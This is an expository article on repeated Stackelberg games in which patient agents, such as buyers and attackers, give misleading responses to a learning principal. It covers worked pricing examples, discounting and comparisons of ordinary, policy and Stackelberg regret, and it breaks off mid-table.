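# How patient agents mislead a principal that learns from them in repeated games

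## The game between a learning principal and an agent that looks ahead

In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and a second player sees that move before responding. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg used the idea in 1934 to study markets in which one firm commits to its output before a rival does, and economists and computer scientists now apply it much more widely. For example, a seller posts a price and a customer decides whether to buy. A tax authority sets the rules that trigger an audit, and taxpayers then file. A security service spreads its patrols over several sites, and an attacker who has watched the patrols picks a target. The first player is called the principal and the second the agent, though many papers use "leader" and "follower" instead.

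The principal's choice is hard because it usually does not know what the agent wants. If the two meet many times, it can try to learn from the agent's responses. This works when each response reflects the agent's interest at that moment, but an agent that expects to return may have a reason to respond differently. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that choose actions that are worse for them now to mislead the principal's learning algorithm and do better later. There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) reports that in 2007 Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky found strategic behaviour among advertisers in search-engine auctions, which reduced the sellers' revenue.

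### One round

The principal commits to an action $x$ from a set $X$. The agent sees $x$ and responds with $y$ from a set $Y$. The principal then receives a payoff $u(x,y)$ and the agent receives $v(x,y)$, both between 0 and 1. The principal's action may be a lottery, such as patrolling a given site with probability two-thirds, in which case the agent sees the probabilities but not the draw.

A defender has one patrol and two sites, A and B. An attacker gains 1 from hitting an unguarded A, 0.5 from hitting an unguarded B, and nothing from hitting a guarded site. The defender's payoff is 1 minus the attacker's gain. If the patrol covers each site half the time, the attacker gains an average of 0.5 from attacking A and 0.25 from attacking B.

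The agent's *myopic best response* is the response that earns it the most in the current round:

$$\mathrm{BR}(x)=\{\,y\in Y : v(x,y)=\max_{y'\in Y} v(x,y')\,\}$$

Against the even split, the attacker strikes A. A defender who knew the attacker's payoffs could predict the response to every split and choose accordingly. It would guard A two-thirds of the time, which holds the attacker to a payoff of 1/3 wherever it strikes and leaves the defender with 2/3. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the principal's best action, given how the agent would respond to each option, together with the agent's response to that action.

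Much of the theory needs a looser notion. An *ε-approximate best response* costs the agent at most ε in the current round:

$$\mathrm{BR}^{\varepsilon}(x)=\{\,y\in Y : v(x,y)\ge \max_{y'\in Y} v(x,y')-\varepsilon\,\}$$

Under the even split, attacking B earns the attacker 0.25 less than its best response, so it is an ε-approximate best response for ε = 0.3 but not for ε = 0.1. The definition doesn't depend on why the attacker chose an action, so it covers slips, near-ties and small deceptions. A principal that can cope with every ε-approximate best response does not need to tell them apart.

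### Many rounds

The same two players now repeat the round $T$ times, and the principal doesn't know $v$. The agent's private payoffs, called its *type*, may stay fixed for the whole game or be drawn at random each round. If they are redrawn, the principal tries to learn their distribution. Before each round, both players have seen all earlier actions and responses, and the principal uses a learning rule to choose its next action from that history.

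A defender who opens with the even split and sees an attack on A learns that the attacker values A more. An attacker who looks ahead might attack B instead. This is a *misleading response*, a response other than the myopic best one, chosen for its effect on what the principal does later. The attacker gets 0.25 less that round, and the defender gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. But if the defender concludes that B is worth more to the attacker and so guards B two-thirds of the time, an attack on A then yields 2/3, twice what the attacker could get from a defender who knew the truth. How attractive this is depends on how much weight the attacker gives to later rounds.

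The usual way to express this weight is a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. The agent chooses its responses to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,v(x_t,y_t)$$

With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 that lies ten rounds ahead counts for $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, today. (Haghtalab and colleagues weight round $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which multiplies the whole sum by a constant and changes no decision.) Adding up the weights gives the *discounted horizon*:

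$$T_\gamma=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}=\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}\approx\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{for large } T$$

The horizon is the number of rounds the agent effectively cares about, which is about 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. These approximations hold only when the game is much longer than the horizon. With γ = 0.99 and 100 rounds, for example, the discount factors sum to about 63. The horizon ranges from 1 at γ = 0, where the agent is myopic, to the full $T$ rounds at γ = 1.

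The principal's own score is usually undiscounted. *Stackelberg regret* compares what the principal earned with what its best fixed action would have earned against an agent that always gives the myopic best response. When the agent's payoffs stay fixed,

$$R(T)=T\max_{x\in X}u(x,\mathrm{br}(x))-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x_t,y_t)\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{br}(x)$ is the myopic best response, with ties broken in the principal's favour so that the standard is as high as possible. In the patrol game the benchmark is 2/3 a round, so a defender who earned 55 over 100 rounds has a regret of about 11.7. Researchers call a learning rule "no-regret" when its regret grows more slowly than $T$, because the loss per round then shrinks towards zero. A regret of $\sqrt{T}$, for instance, comes to 0.1 a round after 100 rounds and 0.01 a round after 10,000. The honest agent in the benchmark is essential.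 *Ordinary regret* takes the agent's observed behaviour as given, and it can look small even when the agent has thoroughly misled the principal.

### A seller and one returning buyer

In the simplest case, a seller faces the same buyer every round. The buyer has a private value $w$ for the good, which is between 0 and 1 and stays the same in every round. The seller posts a price $p_t$, and the buyer accepts ($a_t=1$) or refuses ($a_t=0$). The buyer gets $a_t(w-p_t)$ and the seller gets $a_t p_t$, so both get nothing in a round where the buyer refuses. The seller sees the buyer's decisions but never sees $w$.

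A myopic buyer's answer shows whether $w$ is above or below the price, so a yes at 0.5 and a no at 0.75 place $w$ between the two. A no from a buyer who looks ahead is ambiguous, because the price may be too high or the buyer may be holding out for a lower one. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, call it a lie when the buyer refuses a price below its value. If $w$ = 0.8, a lie at a price of 0.6 costs the buyer 0.2 and a lie at 0.75 costs it 0.05. A buyer who always gave ε-approximate best responses with ε = 0.1 might lie at 0.75 but not at 0.6, and the seller could trust its answer at any price more than 0.1 away from $w$.

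A seller who knew $w$ could charge that price, or a hair less, in every round, so the regret here is

$$R(T)=Tw-\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t p_t$$

Suppose again that $w$ = 0.8, and that over 100 rounds the buyer refuses the first ten offers and then buys 90 times at 0.5. The seller earns 45 against a benchmark of 80, so its regret is 35.

This simple game has a real counterpart in online advertising. Ad exchanges auction space on web pages with a reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. Amin and colleagues point out that a good share of these auctions attract only one bidder. Without a rival bidder, the auction amounts to a take-it-or-leave-it offer at the reserve price. The same advertiser may want thousands of these slots a day.

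Papers vary the set-up in two main ways. Amin and colleagues also study a buyer whose value changes from round to round, drawn from a distribution that the seller does not know. The benchmark is the revenue from the best single price. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that price is 0.5, which sells half the time and brings in 0.25 a round on average. Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, keep the value fixed but assume the seller knows the distribution it came from. They look for the rule with the highest expected revenue, rather than one that does tolerably well whatever the value is, as is usual in the regret literature.

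### What each side knows

The principal knows its own payoffs and little or nothing about the agent's. In the model of Haghtalab and colleagues, the agent knows the principal's learning rule and both players' payoffs (or, if its own payoffs vary over time, the distribution of its future payoffs). The principal announces its learning rule before the first round and sticks to it, and the agent then chooses a plan of responses that maximises its discounted payoff against that rule.

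Vanunts and Drutsa observe that this turns the repeated pricing game into a two-move game in which the seller picks a rule and then the buyer picks a plan. A rule without randomness is a tree of prices, with one branch for yes and one for no at every price. Binary search, for example, opens at 0.5, moves to 0.75 after a yes or 0.25 after a no, and keeps halving the step. Over three rounds, this tree has seven prices and eight possible sequences of answers. The buyer can calculate its discounted surplus for each sequence from the prices along it. The seller does not know $w$, so it cannot do this calculation for the actual buyer. To judge a rule, it has to work out what buyers of every possible value would do.

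The assumption that the agent knows the principal's learning rule is a strong one. Mohri and Muñoz Medina justify it as standard in mechanism design, the part of economics that designs rules for people with private information, and as consistent with practice on ad exchanges. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, make the same assumption and point to its use in work on pricing and security games. A returning agent also has many rounds in which to work out how the principal reacts, so a design that relied on secrecy would be fragile. Without the assumption, a modeller would have to specify what the agent believes about the rule and how it revises those beliefs.

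The assumption narrows the results. A guarantee proved for an agent who knows the rule and plans perfectly against it may not hold for an agent who has misjudged the rule, and the game itself changes if the principal cannot commit to the rule it announced.

### Two readings of the discount factor

One can read γ as a preference or as a probability. Leyton-Brown and Wright give both readings in their lecture slides, *Repeated Games*, and note that the analysis is the same under either.

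On the first reading, the agent prefers its payoffs sooner. Amin and colleagues give examples from advertising. An ad aimed at someone who has just looked at a product online loses its value quickly, and an ad for a film is almost worthless long after the release. Sellers of ad space are in much less of a hurry, so Amin and colleagues discount the buyer's payoffs but not the seller's.

On the second reading, the agent values all rounds equally but may leave before the game ends. If it stays in the game after each round with probability γ, it reaches round $t$ with probability $\gamma^{t-1}$, and its expected total payoff equals the discounted sum above. In a long game it plays $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds on average, which is ten rounds when γ = 0.9.

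Haghtalab and colleagues word this the other way round: the agent leaves with probability γ each round, and another from the same population replaces it. That must be a slip. An agent who left with probability 0.9 would have almost no stake in the future, while in their formula γ = 0.9 describes a fairly patient agent. The consistent reading is that the agent stays with probability γ and leaves with probability 1−γ. The mathematics uses only the discounted sum, so nothing else changes. (Vanunts and Drutsa make a smaller slip of the same sort, when they describe the weight on round $t$ as the chance that play lasts exactly $t$ rounds. It should be at least $t$.)

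A principal that expects a successor from the same population to replace a departing agent can be more patient than any single agent, because it still has all $T$ rounds to play. If the whole game ended when the agent left, the principal would face the same uncertainty as the agent and should discount at the same rate. Albert and colleagues, however, give both players the same discounting.

### Agents who do not come back

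The motive to mislead disappears if every round brings a new agent. Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton studied pricing in this setting in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003). As the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* page describes it, the seller faces a pool of buyers who each want at most one copy of an item such as a song. The buyers may all share one value, they may draw their values independently from one distribution, or an adversary may set the values without regard to the seller's random choices. The seller still adjusts its price based on earlier answers, but a buyer who turns down a good price misses the chance to buy, and any lower price that follows goes to somebody else. Amin and colleagues note that answering honestly is therefore each buyer's best policy, provided that the price a buyer sees depends only on earlier buyers.

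Replacing the agent each round removes its reason to lie, but changing only its payoffs does not, because a returning buyer whose value changes every round still gains from later low prices. Many papers on learning in Stackelberg games avoid this problem by assuming that the agent responds myopically. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, for example, assume that the agent's type is drawn at random each round and that the agent best-responds to the current action. They prove that even with this agent, which never lies, a principal who starts out knowing nothing about the possible types and sees only the responses cannot achieve regret that grows more slowly than $T$. If the principal also learns the agent's type after each round, regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is possible, up to logarithmic factors.

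*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) studies a version of the reverse problem, in which a patient principal exploits an agent that runs a learning algorithm.

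## Working out when a misleading response pays

To decide whether to give a misleading response, the agent compares its loss in the current round with the discounted gain from all later rounds that the response changes. One can do this calculation by hand in small games.

### Loss now against gain later

Suppose that $y^*$ is the agent's myopic best response in round $t$ and that it is considering another response, $y$. Let $(x_s,y_s)$ be the play in a later round $s$ if it chooses $y^*$ now, and $(x'_s,y'_s)$ the play if it chooses $y$. The misleading response pays if

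$$v(x_t,y^*)-v(x_t,y)\;<\;\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,s-t}\big[v(x'_s,y'_s)-v(x_s,y_s)\big]$$

The left side is the immediate loss and the right side is the discounted gain. The result depends on the size of the immediate loss, how soon and how strongly the principal reacts, and γ.

In the patrol game, the misleading attack on B lowers the attacker's immediate payoff by 0.25. If that one attack persuades the defender to guard B two-thirds of the time from then on, each later attack on A adds 1/3 to the attacker's payoff compared with an honest response. Misleading the defender is therefore worthwhile if 0.25 is less than $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$, which requires a discount factor γ above 3/7, or about 0.43. The later attacks on A do not reveal the deception, because a defender who thinks B is the better target expects the attacker to be indifferent between the two sites at that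 split.

The same lie is less attractive if the defender reacts less strongly or more slowly. If the defender shifts only to guarding one site 55% of the time, the attacker gains 0.1 a round, and the lie is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.71. If the defender makes the full change but waits until the fifth round after the attack, γ must be above about 0.73.

The gain also has a ceiling. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so even an immediate and drastic reaction is worth at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ to the agent. Haghtalab and colleagues prove a general version of this by contradiction. If an agent's best plan contained a response that lost more than the ceiling, the agent could replace that response with the honest one and gain more today than it could lose later. With γ = 0.2 the ceiling is 0.25. With γ = 0.9 it is 9, which rules out no responses because the agent can't lose more than 1 on any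 single response.

The same comparison applies beyond patrols and prices. Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, study a principal who asks the agent to report its type every round and sees neither the agent's actions nor its payoffs. The misleading response there may be a false report, which the agent weighs in the same way. The weights also don't have to be powers of γ. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) states some of its results for any positive weights $\gamma_1\ge\gamma_2\ge\dots$, in which case $\gamma_s/\gamma_t$ replaces $\gamma^{s-t}$ in the inequality.

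### One lie to a seller who halves the interval

In this example, a seller uses binary search, the repeated halving described earlier. The buyer's value is $w$ = 0.8, its discount factor is 0.9, and the game never ends.

An honest buyer accepts prices of 0.5 and 0.75, refuses 0.875 and 0.8125, and soon pays almost 0.8. A buyer who refuses 0.5 once and accepts everything after that is then offered 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, approaching 0.5 from below.

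| Round | Honest buyer: price and answer | Discounted surplus | One lie: price and answer | Discounted surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, yes | 0.300 | 0.5, no | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75, yes | 0.045 | 0.25, yes | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.875, no | 0 | 0.375, yes | 0.344 |
| 4 | 0.8125, no | 0 | 0.4375, yes | 0.264 |
| 5 | 0.78125, yes | 0.012 | 0.46875, yes | 0.217 |
| 6 | 0.796875, yes | 0.002 | 0.484375, yes | 0.186 |
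| 7 onwards | close to 0.8 | 0.001 | close to 0.5 | 1.602 |
| Total | | 0.36 | | 3.11 |

By lying, the agent loses 0.3 in the first round but raises its discounted surplus from all later rounds from about 0.06 to 3.11, so the gain is roughly ten times the loss.

To see how patient the buyer has to be, write both totals as functions of γ. After the lie, the price in round $t$ is $0.5-2^{-t}$ and the buyer's surplus is $0.3+2^{-t}$. Summing from round 2 gives

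$$\text{one lie: }\ \frac{0.3\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{2(2-\gamma)}\qquad\quad \text{honest: }\ 0.3+0.05\gamma+0.01875\gamma^4+\dots$$

At γ = 0.39, the lie is worth 0.313, less than the 0.320 from honesty. At γ = 0.4, the lie is worth 0.325, more than the 0.321 from honesty. The two are equal at a γ of about 0.396, so even a buyer whose horizon is well under two rounds can do better by lying.

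That threshold is for choosing between refusing 0.5 and complete honesty, but the buyer could also accept 0.5 and refuse 0.75. This smaller lie costs only 0.05 and keeps all later prices below 0.75. It beats honesty once γ passes about 0.24, and at γ = 0.4 it brings the buyer's total to 0.338, more than either of the other plans. Refusing 0.5 becomes the better lie only when γ passes about 0.41. A designer can therefore show that honesty is not optimal by finding one plan that beats it, but cannot show that honesty is optimal by ruling out only one plan.

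### Why the response can be far from the myopic best one

The buyer who refuses 0.5 gives up a surplus of 0.3, the largest it would have made in any round by answering honestly. The refusal is still worthwhile because it permanently rules out every price above 0.5. Halving is what Mohri and Muñoz Medina call consistent: after a refusal the seller never again asks for more than the refused price, and after an acceptance it never asks for less than the accepted one. This is sensible against an honest buyer, whose answers correctly bound $w$, but a patient buyer can use it to keep the price low. Mohri and Muñoz Medina conclude that binary search is "too aggressive" for such a buyer, and that the seller's regret grows in proportion to $T$.

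Even a very impatient buyer lies when the price is close enough to its value $w$. Refusing a price $p$ costs the buyer $w-p$, which shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches $w$, while the benefit of lowering the seller's later prices does not shrink. Suppose $w$ = 0.51. Accepting 0.5 earns the buyer 0.01, but the seller then raises the price to 0.75 and does not offer less than 0.51 again until round 7. Refusing 0.5 gives the buyer a surplus of 0.26 in the next round, so the lie pays at a γ of only 0.04.

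Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, generalizes this observation to pricing rules that do not depend on the length of the game and that, after moving up or down from a price, never go back past it. If such a rule opens with a price strictly between 0 and 1 and can cut its price twice in succession below the opening offer, then for some buyer value the seller's regret is proportional to $T$, whatever the buyer's discounting.

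The proof considers a buyer whose value is a small amount ε above the opening price. If the buyer lets the price rise, it earns at most ε per round. If it refuses until the price has fallen by Δ and then accepts every offer, it earns at least Δ + ε in every later round. For a small enough ε, the second plan earns the buyer more under any fixed set of discount weights. The buyer therefore never lets the price rise, and the seller loses at least ε every round. This loss may be very small if the buyer is impatient, but it does not shrink over time.

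A buyer can also lie by accepting a price above its value. In Drutsa's example, a seller opens at a price of 1 and, if the buyer accepts, charges nothing from then on. A buyer with $w$ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9 loses 0.2 by accepting and gains 7.2 afterwards. Under halving, accepting can only raise later prices, so a buyer never gains by overpaying.

### How many lies

If one lie is good, a second may be better. After several refusals in a row, suppose the seller's next price is $p$. A buyer who accepts from now on will pay $p$, then $1.5p$, then $1.75p$ and so on, approaching $2p$. If it refuses once more and then accepts everything, it will face $0.5p$, $0.75p$, $0.875p$ and so on, starting one round later. In each later round this is exactly $p$ less than it would otherwise have paid. The extra refusal costs $w-p$ now and gains $p$ in every later round, so it pays if

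$$w-p<\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,p,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad p>(1-\gamma)\,w$$

With $w$ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the buyer keeps refusing as long as the price is above 0.08. At 0.25, a refusal costs 0.55 and gains 2.25. At 0.125, it costs 0.675 and gains 1.125. At 0.0625, it would cost 0.7375 and gain only 0.5625, so the buyer starts to accept. One lie is worth 3.11 in total, two 4.64, three 5.00 and four 4.88. Three lies followed by permanent acceptance is the best plan here, even counting plans that mix refusals and acceptances in other orders.

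The buyer stops lying once the price is low because refusing would then give up a gain of nearly $w$, and halving an already low price saves little. By the third lie, the buyer is giving up 0.675 out of a value of 0.8, so that lie is further from the myopic best response than the first was.

The seller's price then settles just below 0.125. An honest buyer with a value of 0.125 would give the same answers (if it refused when indifferent), so the seller cannot detect the lie from the record. With γ = 0.99, which makes the buyer's horizon ten times longer, the cut-off falls to 0.008. The buyer then lies six times instead of three, and the price settles near 0.016, an eighth of its earlier level.

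An agent that lies in this game loses only the surplus it forgoes. In some other models, the agent also incurs a direct penalty for manipulation, for example one proportional to the square of the distortion, which changes the calculation.

### Solving the whole price tree

Rules other than halving rarely give such a neat formula, but there is a general method. The buyer's best plan is the most valuable path through the seller's tree of prices. Let $n$ be a node of the tree, $p_n$ its price and $t(n)$ the round in which the seller reaches it. Let $n_{\text{yes}}$ and $n_{\text{no}}$ be the nodes that follow an acceptance and a refusal. Mohri and Muñoz Medina show that the most the buyer can earn from node $n$ onwards is

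$$S(n)=\max\Big\{\gamma^{\,t(n)-1}(w-p_n)+S(n_{\text{yes}}),\;\; S(n_{\text{no}})\Big\}$$

with $S$ equal to zero after the last round. The first term is the value of accepting and the second is the value of refusing, which earns nothing now. The loss-against-gain inequality is the case where the second term is larger even though $p_n$ is below $w$. The same formula covers a seller who repeats a refused price for several rounds to deter lies, since the repetition only changes the round in which the seller reaches each later node.

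We solve a tree by starting in the last round and working backwards. In an example with three rounds of halving, again with $w$ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the weights on the rounds are 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

| Round | Price | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.547 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.344 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.142 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 0.875 | −0.061 | 0 | no |
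| 2 | 0.25 | 0.495 + 0.344 = 0.839 | 0.547 | yes |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.045 + 0 = 0.045 | 0.142 | no (a lie) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.142 = 0.442 | 0.839 | no (a lie) |

The buyer does best by refusing the price of 0.5 and then accepting 0.25 and 0.375, which gives a discounted surplus of 0.839, compared with 0.345 for an honest buyer. The seller earns 0.625 over the three rounds, half of the 1.25 it would have earned from an honest buyer and about a quarter of the 2.4 it could have charged if it had known $w$.

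The table also gives the buyer's best response to prices it never meets. If it had accepted 0.5 by mistake, it would have lied at 0.75. It would accept 0.25 because only one round would remain, and a further price cut would not be worth waiting for. In the endless game, it refuses both 0.25 and 0.125.

With only two rounds of halving, the plan is even easier to find. An agent that refuses 0.5 earns 0.55γ in the second round, while one that accepts it earns 0.3 + 0.05γ in total, so lying is more profitable when γ is above 0.6. In the endless game, the same lie was more profitable when γ was above about 0.4, because the benefit lasted longer.

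The tree doubles in width with each round, so 20 rounds already contain about a million prices. For long games, researchers therefore put bounds on $S$ instead of calculating it at every node. Let δ be the furthest the price can ever fall below $p$ after a refusal. A refusal then earns the buyer at most $w-p+\delta$ in each later round. If the buyer refuses, this must be worth more than accepting today:

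$$w-p<\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(w-p+\delta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad w-p<\frac{\gamma}{1-2\gamma}\,\delta\quad\text{when }\gamma<\tfrac12$$

This is the simplest case of an inequality that Drutsa proves for any decreasing discount weights. With γ = 0.2, a buyer might lie at the opening price of 0.5 only if its value is less than 0.167 above that price. If it accepts and the seller moves to 0.75, the price can no longer fall below 0.5, and the buyer might lie only if its value is less than 0.083 above the new price. When γ is 1/2 or more, the inequality no longer limits which buyers might lie, and the seller has to reduce the benefit of refusing in some other way.

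### How sharply the seller reacts

The bound also suggests that a rule which moves its price less after each refusal should face smaller lies. One can check this with a rule that Amin and colleagues call Monotone. The seller opens at 1, multiplies its price by a factor β after every refusal, and leaves the price unchanged after every acceptance. One more refusal at price $p$ saves the buyer $(1-\beta)p$ in every later round. In an endless game, the buyer accepts the first price that satisfies

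$$w-p\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\beta)\,p$$

For $w$ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the results are as follows.

| β | Price the buyer accepts | Round of first sale | Surplus given up in the costliest lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.540 | 13 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.732 | 32 | 0.06 |

Cutting the price by half makes it worthwhile for the buyer to give up more than half its value in one round. With cuts of 1%, the buyer still lies eight times, but each lie is within 0.06 of the myopic best response. However, the price then falls so slowly that the seller sells nothing for the first 31 rounds.

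### When lies come

An agent has no reason to lie in the last round, or in any other round where its response doesn't affect what follows, because it can't recover the loss later. Amin and colleagues use this in a rule called Phased, for a buyer whose value changes from round to round. Each phase begins with rounds in which the seller tries every price on a list, and ends with rounds in which it charges the price that earned the most. The buyer has no reason to lie in the second part of a phase, because the seller ignores those answers. It may lie during the trials, but as they take up more of the phase, it has to give up more surplus and gets fewer low-price rounds in return. If the trials filled the whole phase, the buyer would have no reason to lie.

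Lies tend to come early because an early lie affects more rounds. Amin and colleagues prove that under Monotone, every refusal comes before every acceptance. Accepting a price leaves it unchanged, so a buyer who accepts a price and refuses it in the next round has started trying to lower it with fewer rounds left to benefit. They show that moving the refusal ahead of the acceptance always gives the buyer more.

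An early lie can come after the first round. The buyer with γ = 0.4 accepts 0.5 and lies in round 2, when lying means giving up much less. The pattern also depends on how the agent discounts. With a constant γ in an endless game, the total weight of the future relative to the present is the same in every round. Drutsa instead considers a buyer who weights round $t$ by $1/(t(t+1))$. For this buyer, all later rounds together count exactly $t$ times as much as the current one, so they count the same as the present in round 1 but ten times as much in round 10. Such a buyer may answer honestly at the start and find the same lie worth telling later.

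## What a standard learning guarantee is worth against such an agent

A seller who does not know what a buyer will pay might use a standard learning algorithm such as UCB or EXP3. Both are designed for *bandit* problems like pricing, where the seller sees what its chosen price earned but not what other prices would have earned. UCB keeps an optimistic estimate of the average revenue from each price and charges the price with the highest estimate. EXP3 picks prices at random and gradually shifts probability towards those that have earned more. Both are no-regret algorithms, but only in the sense of ordinary regret. Against a patient buyer, the seller can lose almost all the revenue it could have had even when this guarantee holds.

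### A buyer who accepts only very low prices

Amin and colleagues show this with a buyer that refuses every price above some small threshold, however much it values the good. Suppose the seller can charge any multiple of 0.05 up to 1, the buyer's value is $w$ = 0.8, and the buyer accepts only the lowest price, 0.05. Over a million rounds, the best fixed price in hindsight is 0.05, which earns 50,000, because every other price would have earned nothing.

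*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives a bound of $\sqrt{7Tk\ln k}$ on the ordinary regret of EXP3 with $k$ options over $T$ rounds. For 20 prices and a million rounds this is about 20,500, so the seller can expect to earn between 29,500 and 50,000. A seller who knew $w$ could have earned 800,000. Ordinary regret is therefore at most about 0.02 a round, and this bound shrinks as the game gets longer, but Stackelberg regret remains at least 0.75 a round. With a finer list of prices, the buyer could set its threshold closer to zero, and the seller's loss would approach $wT$.

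The algorithm has found the best price against the answers it received, but the buyer chose those answers to make that price low. In effect, the two players have swapped roles, with the buyer committing to a threshold and the seller adapting to it. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proves more generally that a no-regret learner facing an opponent who repeats one strategy will settle on a best response to it, so the opponent can obtain the payoff of a Stackelberg leader. Some algorithms meet a stricter standard, no swap regret, which also compares each action with the best replacement for it in the rounds where the learner used it. In finite games where the players know each other's payoffs, this standard stops the opponent from getting more than the leader's payoff. That is little help to a seller, because a buyer who leads the pricing game already gets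 nearly the whole value of the good.

### Why faster learning makes it worse

Let θ be the buyer's threshold. Whenever the seller charges more than θ, it earns nothing and adds θ to its ordinary regret. If its ordinary regret is at most $R$, it can do this in at most $R/\theta$ rounds. The buyer goes without the good in those rounds, so halving the regret bound halves the longest wait it might face. Amin and colleagues likewise point out that the smaller the learner's regret, the sooner its prices fall.

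A simpler pricing rule shows how the seller's speed affects the buyer's decision. The seller tries the same 20 prices from lowest to highest, then spends the rest of the 100,000 rounds charging the price that earned the most. A fast seller goes through the list once, and a slow seller goes through it ten times. The buyer has $w$ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99 and picks the threshold that maximizes its discounted surplus.

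| | Fast seller | Slow seller |
|---|---|---|
| Regret if the buyer is honest | 9.2 | 92 |
| Patient buyer's best threshold | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary regret against that buyer | 0.95 | 81 |
| Stackelberg regret against that buyer | 75,001 | 20,081 |

Against the fast seller, a threshold of 0.05 costs the buyer 5.0 in discounted surplus during the trials, compared with answering honestly, and gains it 61.3 afterwards. Against the slow seller, the same threshold costs 23.7 and gains only 10.0, because the low price arrives after 200 rounds instead of 20. The buyer does better against this seller with a threshold of 0.60, and could do somewhat better still by accepting higher prices in some of the trials. The fast seller does better with honest buyers and has lower ordinary regret, but it loses almost four times as much to the patient buyer.

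### Why policy regret does not help

Arora, Dekel and Tewari had already criticised ordinary regret for a related reason. Its benchmark describes an impossible situation in which the learner acts differently but the opponent still reacts to what the learner really did. Suppose an opponent looks only at the learner's first action and, if it was a particular one, makes every later round a total loss. A learner who took that action has no ordinary regret, because nothing it did later could have helped, even though a different first action would have avoided the loss. A learner can even achieve low ordinary regret by provoking the opponent into making every option equally bad.

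They proposed *policy regret*, which compares the learner's result with what it would have earned by playing one fixed action from the start, given how the opponent would have reacted to that action. To compare the measures in the pricing game, let $B(h,p)$ be 1 if the buyer accepts price $p$ after history $h$, and 0 if it refuses. Let $h_t$ be the actual history before round $t$, and $h_t^{p}$ the history that would have arisen if the seller had charged $p$ in every round. Each kind of regret is a benchmark minus the seller's actual revenue.

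| Measure | Benchmark | What the comparison holds fixed | Benchmark in the million-round example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | $\max_p \sum_t p\,B(h_t,p)$ | the buyer's plan and the actual history | 50,000 |
| Policy regret | $\max_p \sum_t p\,B(h_t^{p},p)$ | the buyer's plan | 50,000 |
| Stackelberg regret | $\max_{p\le w}\,pT = wT$ | only the buyer's value | 800,000 |

The threshold buyer gives the same answer to a price whatever came before, so $B$ does not depend on the history and the first two benchmarks are equal. Policy regret is normally the harder measure to keep low. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against opponents with unlimited memory. If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds, they achieve policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ by holding each action for a batch of rounds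 and giving the algorithm the average result. The threshold buyer needs no memory, so a seller can easily have low policy regret against it and still lose nearly everything, as Amin and colleagues and Mohri and Muñoz Medina both point out.

Policy regret accounts for how the buyer's answers would change with the seller's prices, but it assumes the buyer's plan stays the same. The buyer chose that plan because the seller was going to learn from its answers. If the seller had instead announced a price of 0.75 for every round, the buyer would have gained nothing by refusing, so it would have accepted every time and the seller would have earned 750,000.

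*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that ordinary and policy regret can also conflict. In its example, a learner earns 1/2 for repeating the action it took in the last two rounds, 1 for switching after two identical actions, and nothing if its last two actions differed. Repeating one action forever earns 1/2 a round, the most that any strategy can average in the long run. But its ordinary regret is also 1/2 a round, because the other action would have earned 1 each time. To have low ordinary regret, the learner must earn almost nothing. The paper also proves that the conflict disappears in two-player games where both sides use no-regret algorithms that react only gradually to recent play, but a buyer who plans against a known pricing rule need not use such an algorithm.

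### Why Stackelberg regret is the better measure

A better-informed seller could earn the Stackelberg benchmark, because a buyer has no reason to refuse a fixed price just under its value. Regret against this benchmark also includes the harm a learning rule does by giving the buyer a reason to lie. Amin and colleagues introduced this measure for pricing as "strategic regret". *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) introduced the name "Stackelberg regret" for the same idea in classification, where the benchmark accounts for how the same agents would have responded to a different classifier.

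The choice of measure matters even when agents are myopic. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, consider senders who can alter their emails slightly to get past a spam filter. The learner has two filters, $h$ and $h'$, with these error rates:

| | Emails altered to suit $h$ | Emails altered to suit $h'$ |
|---|---|---|
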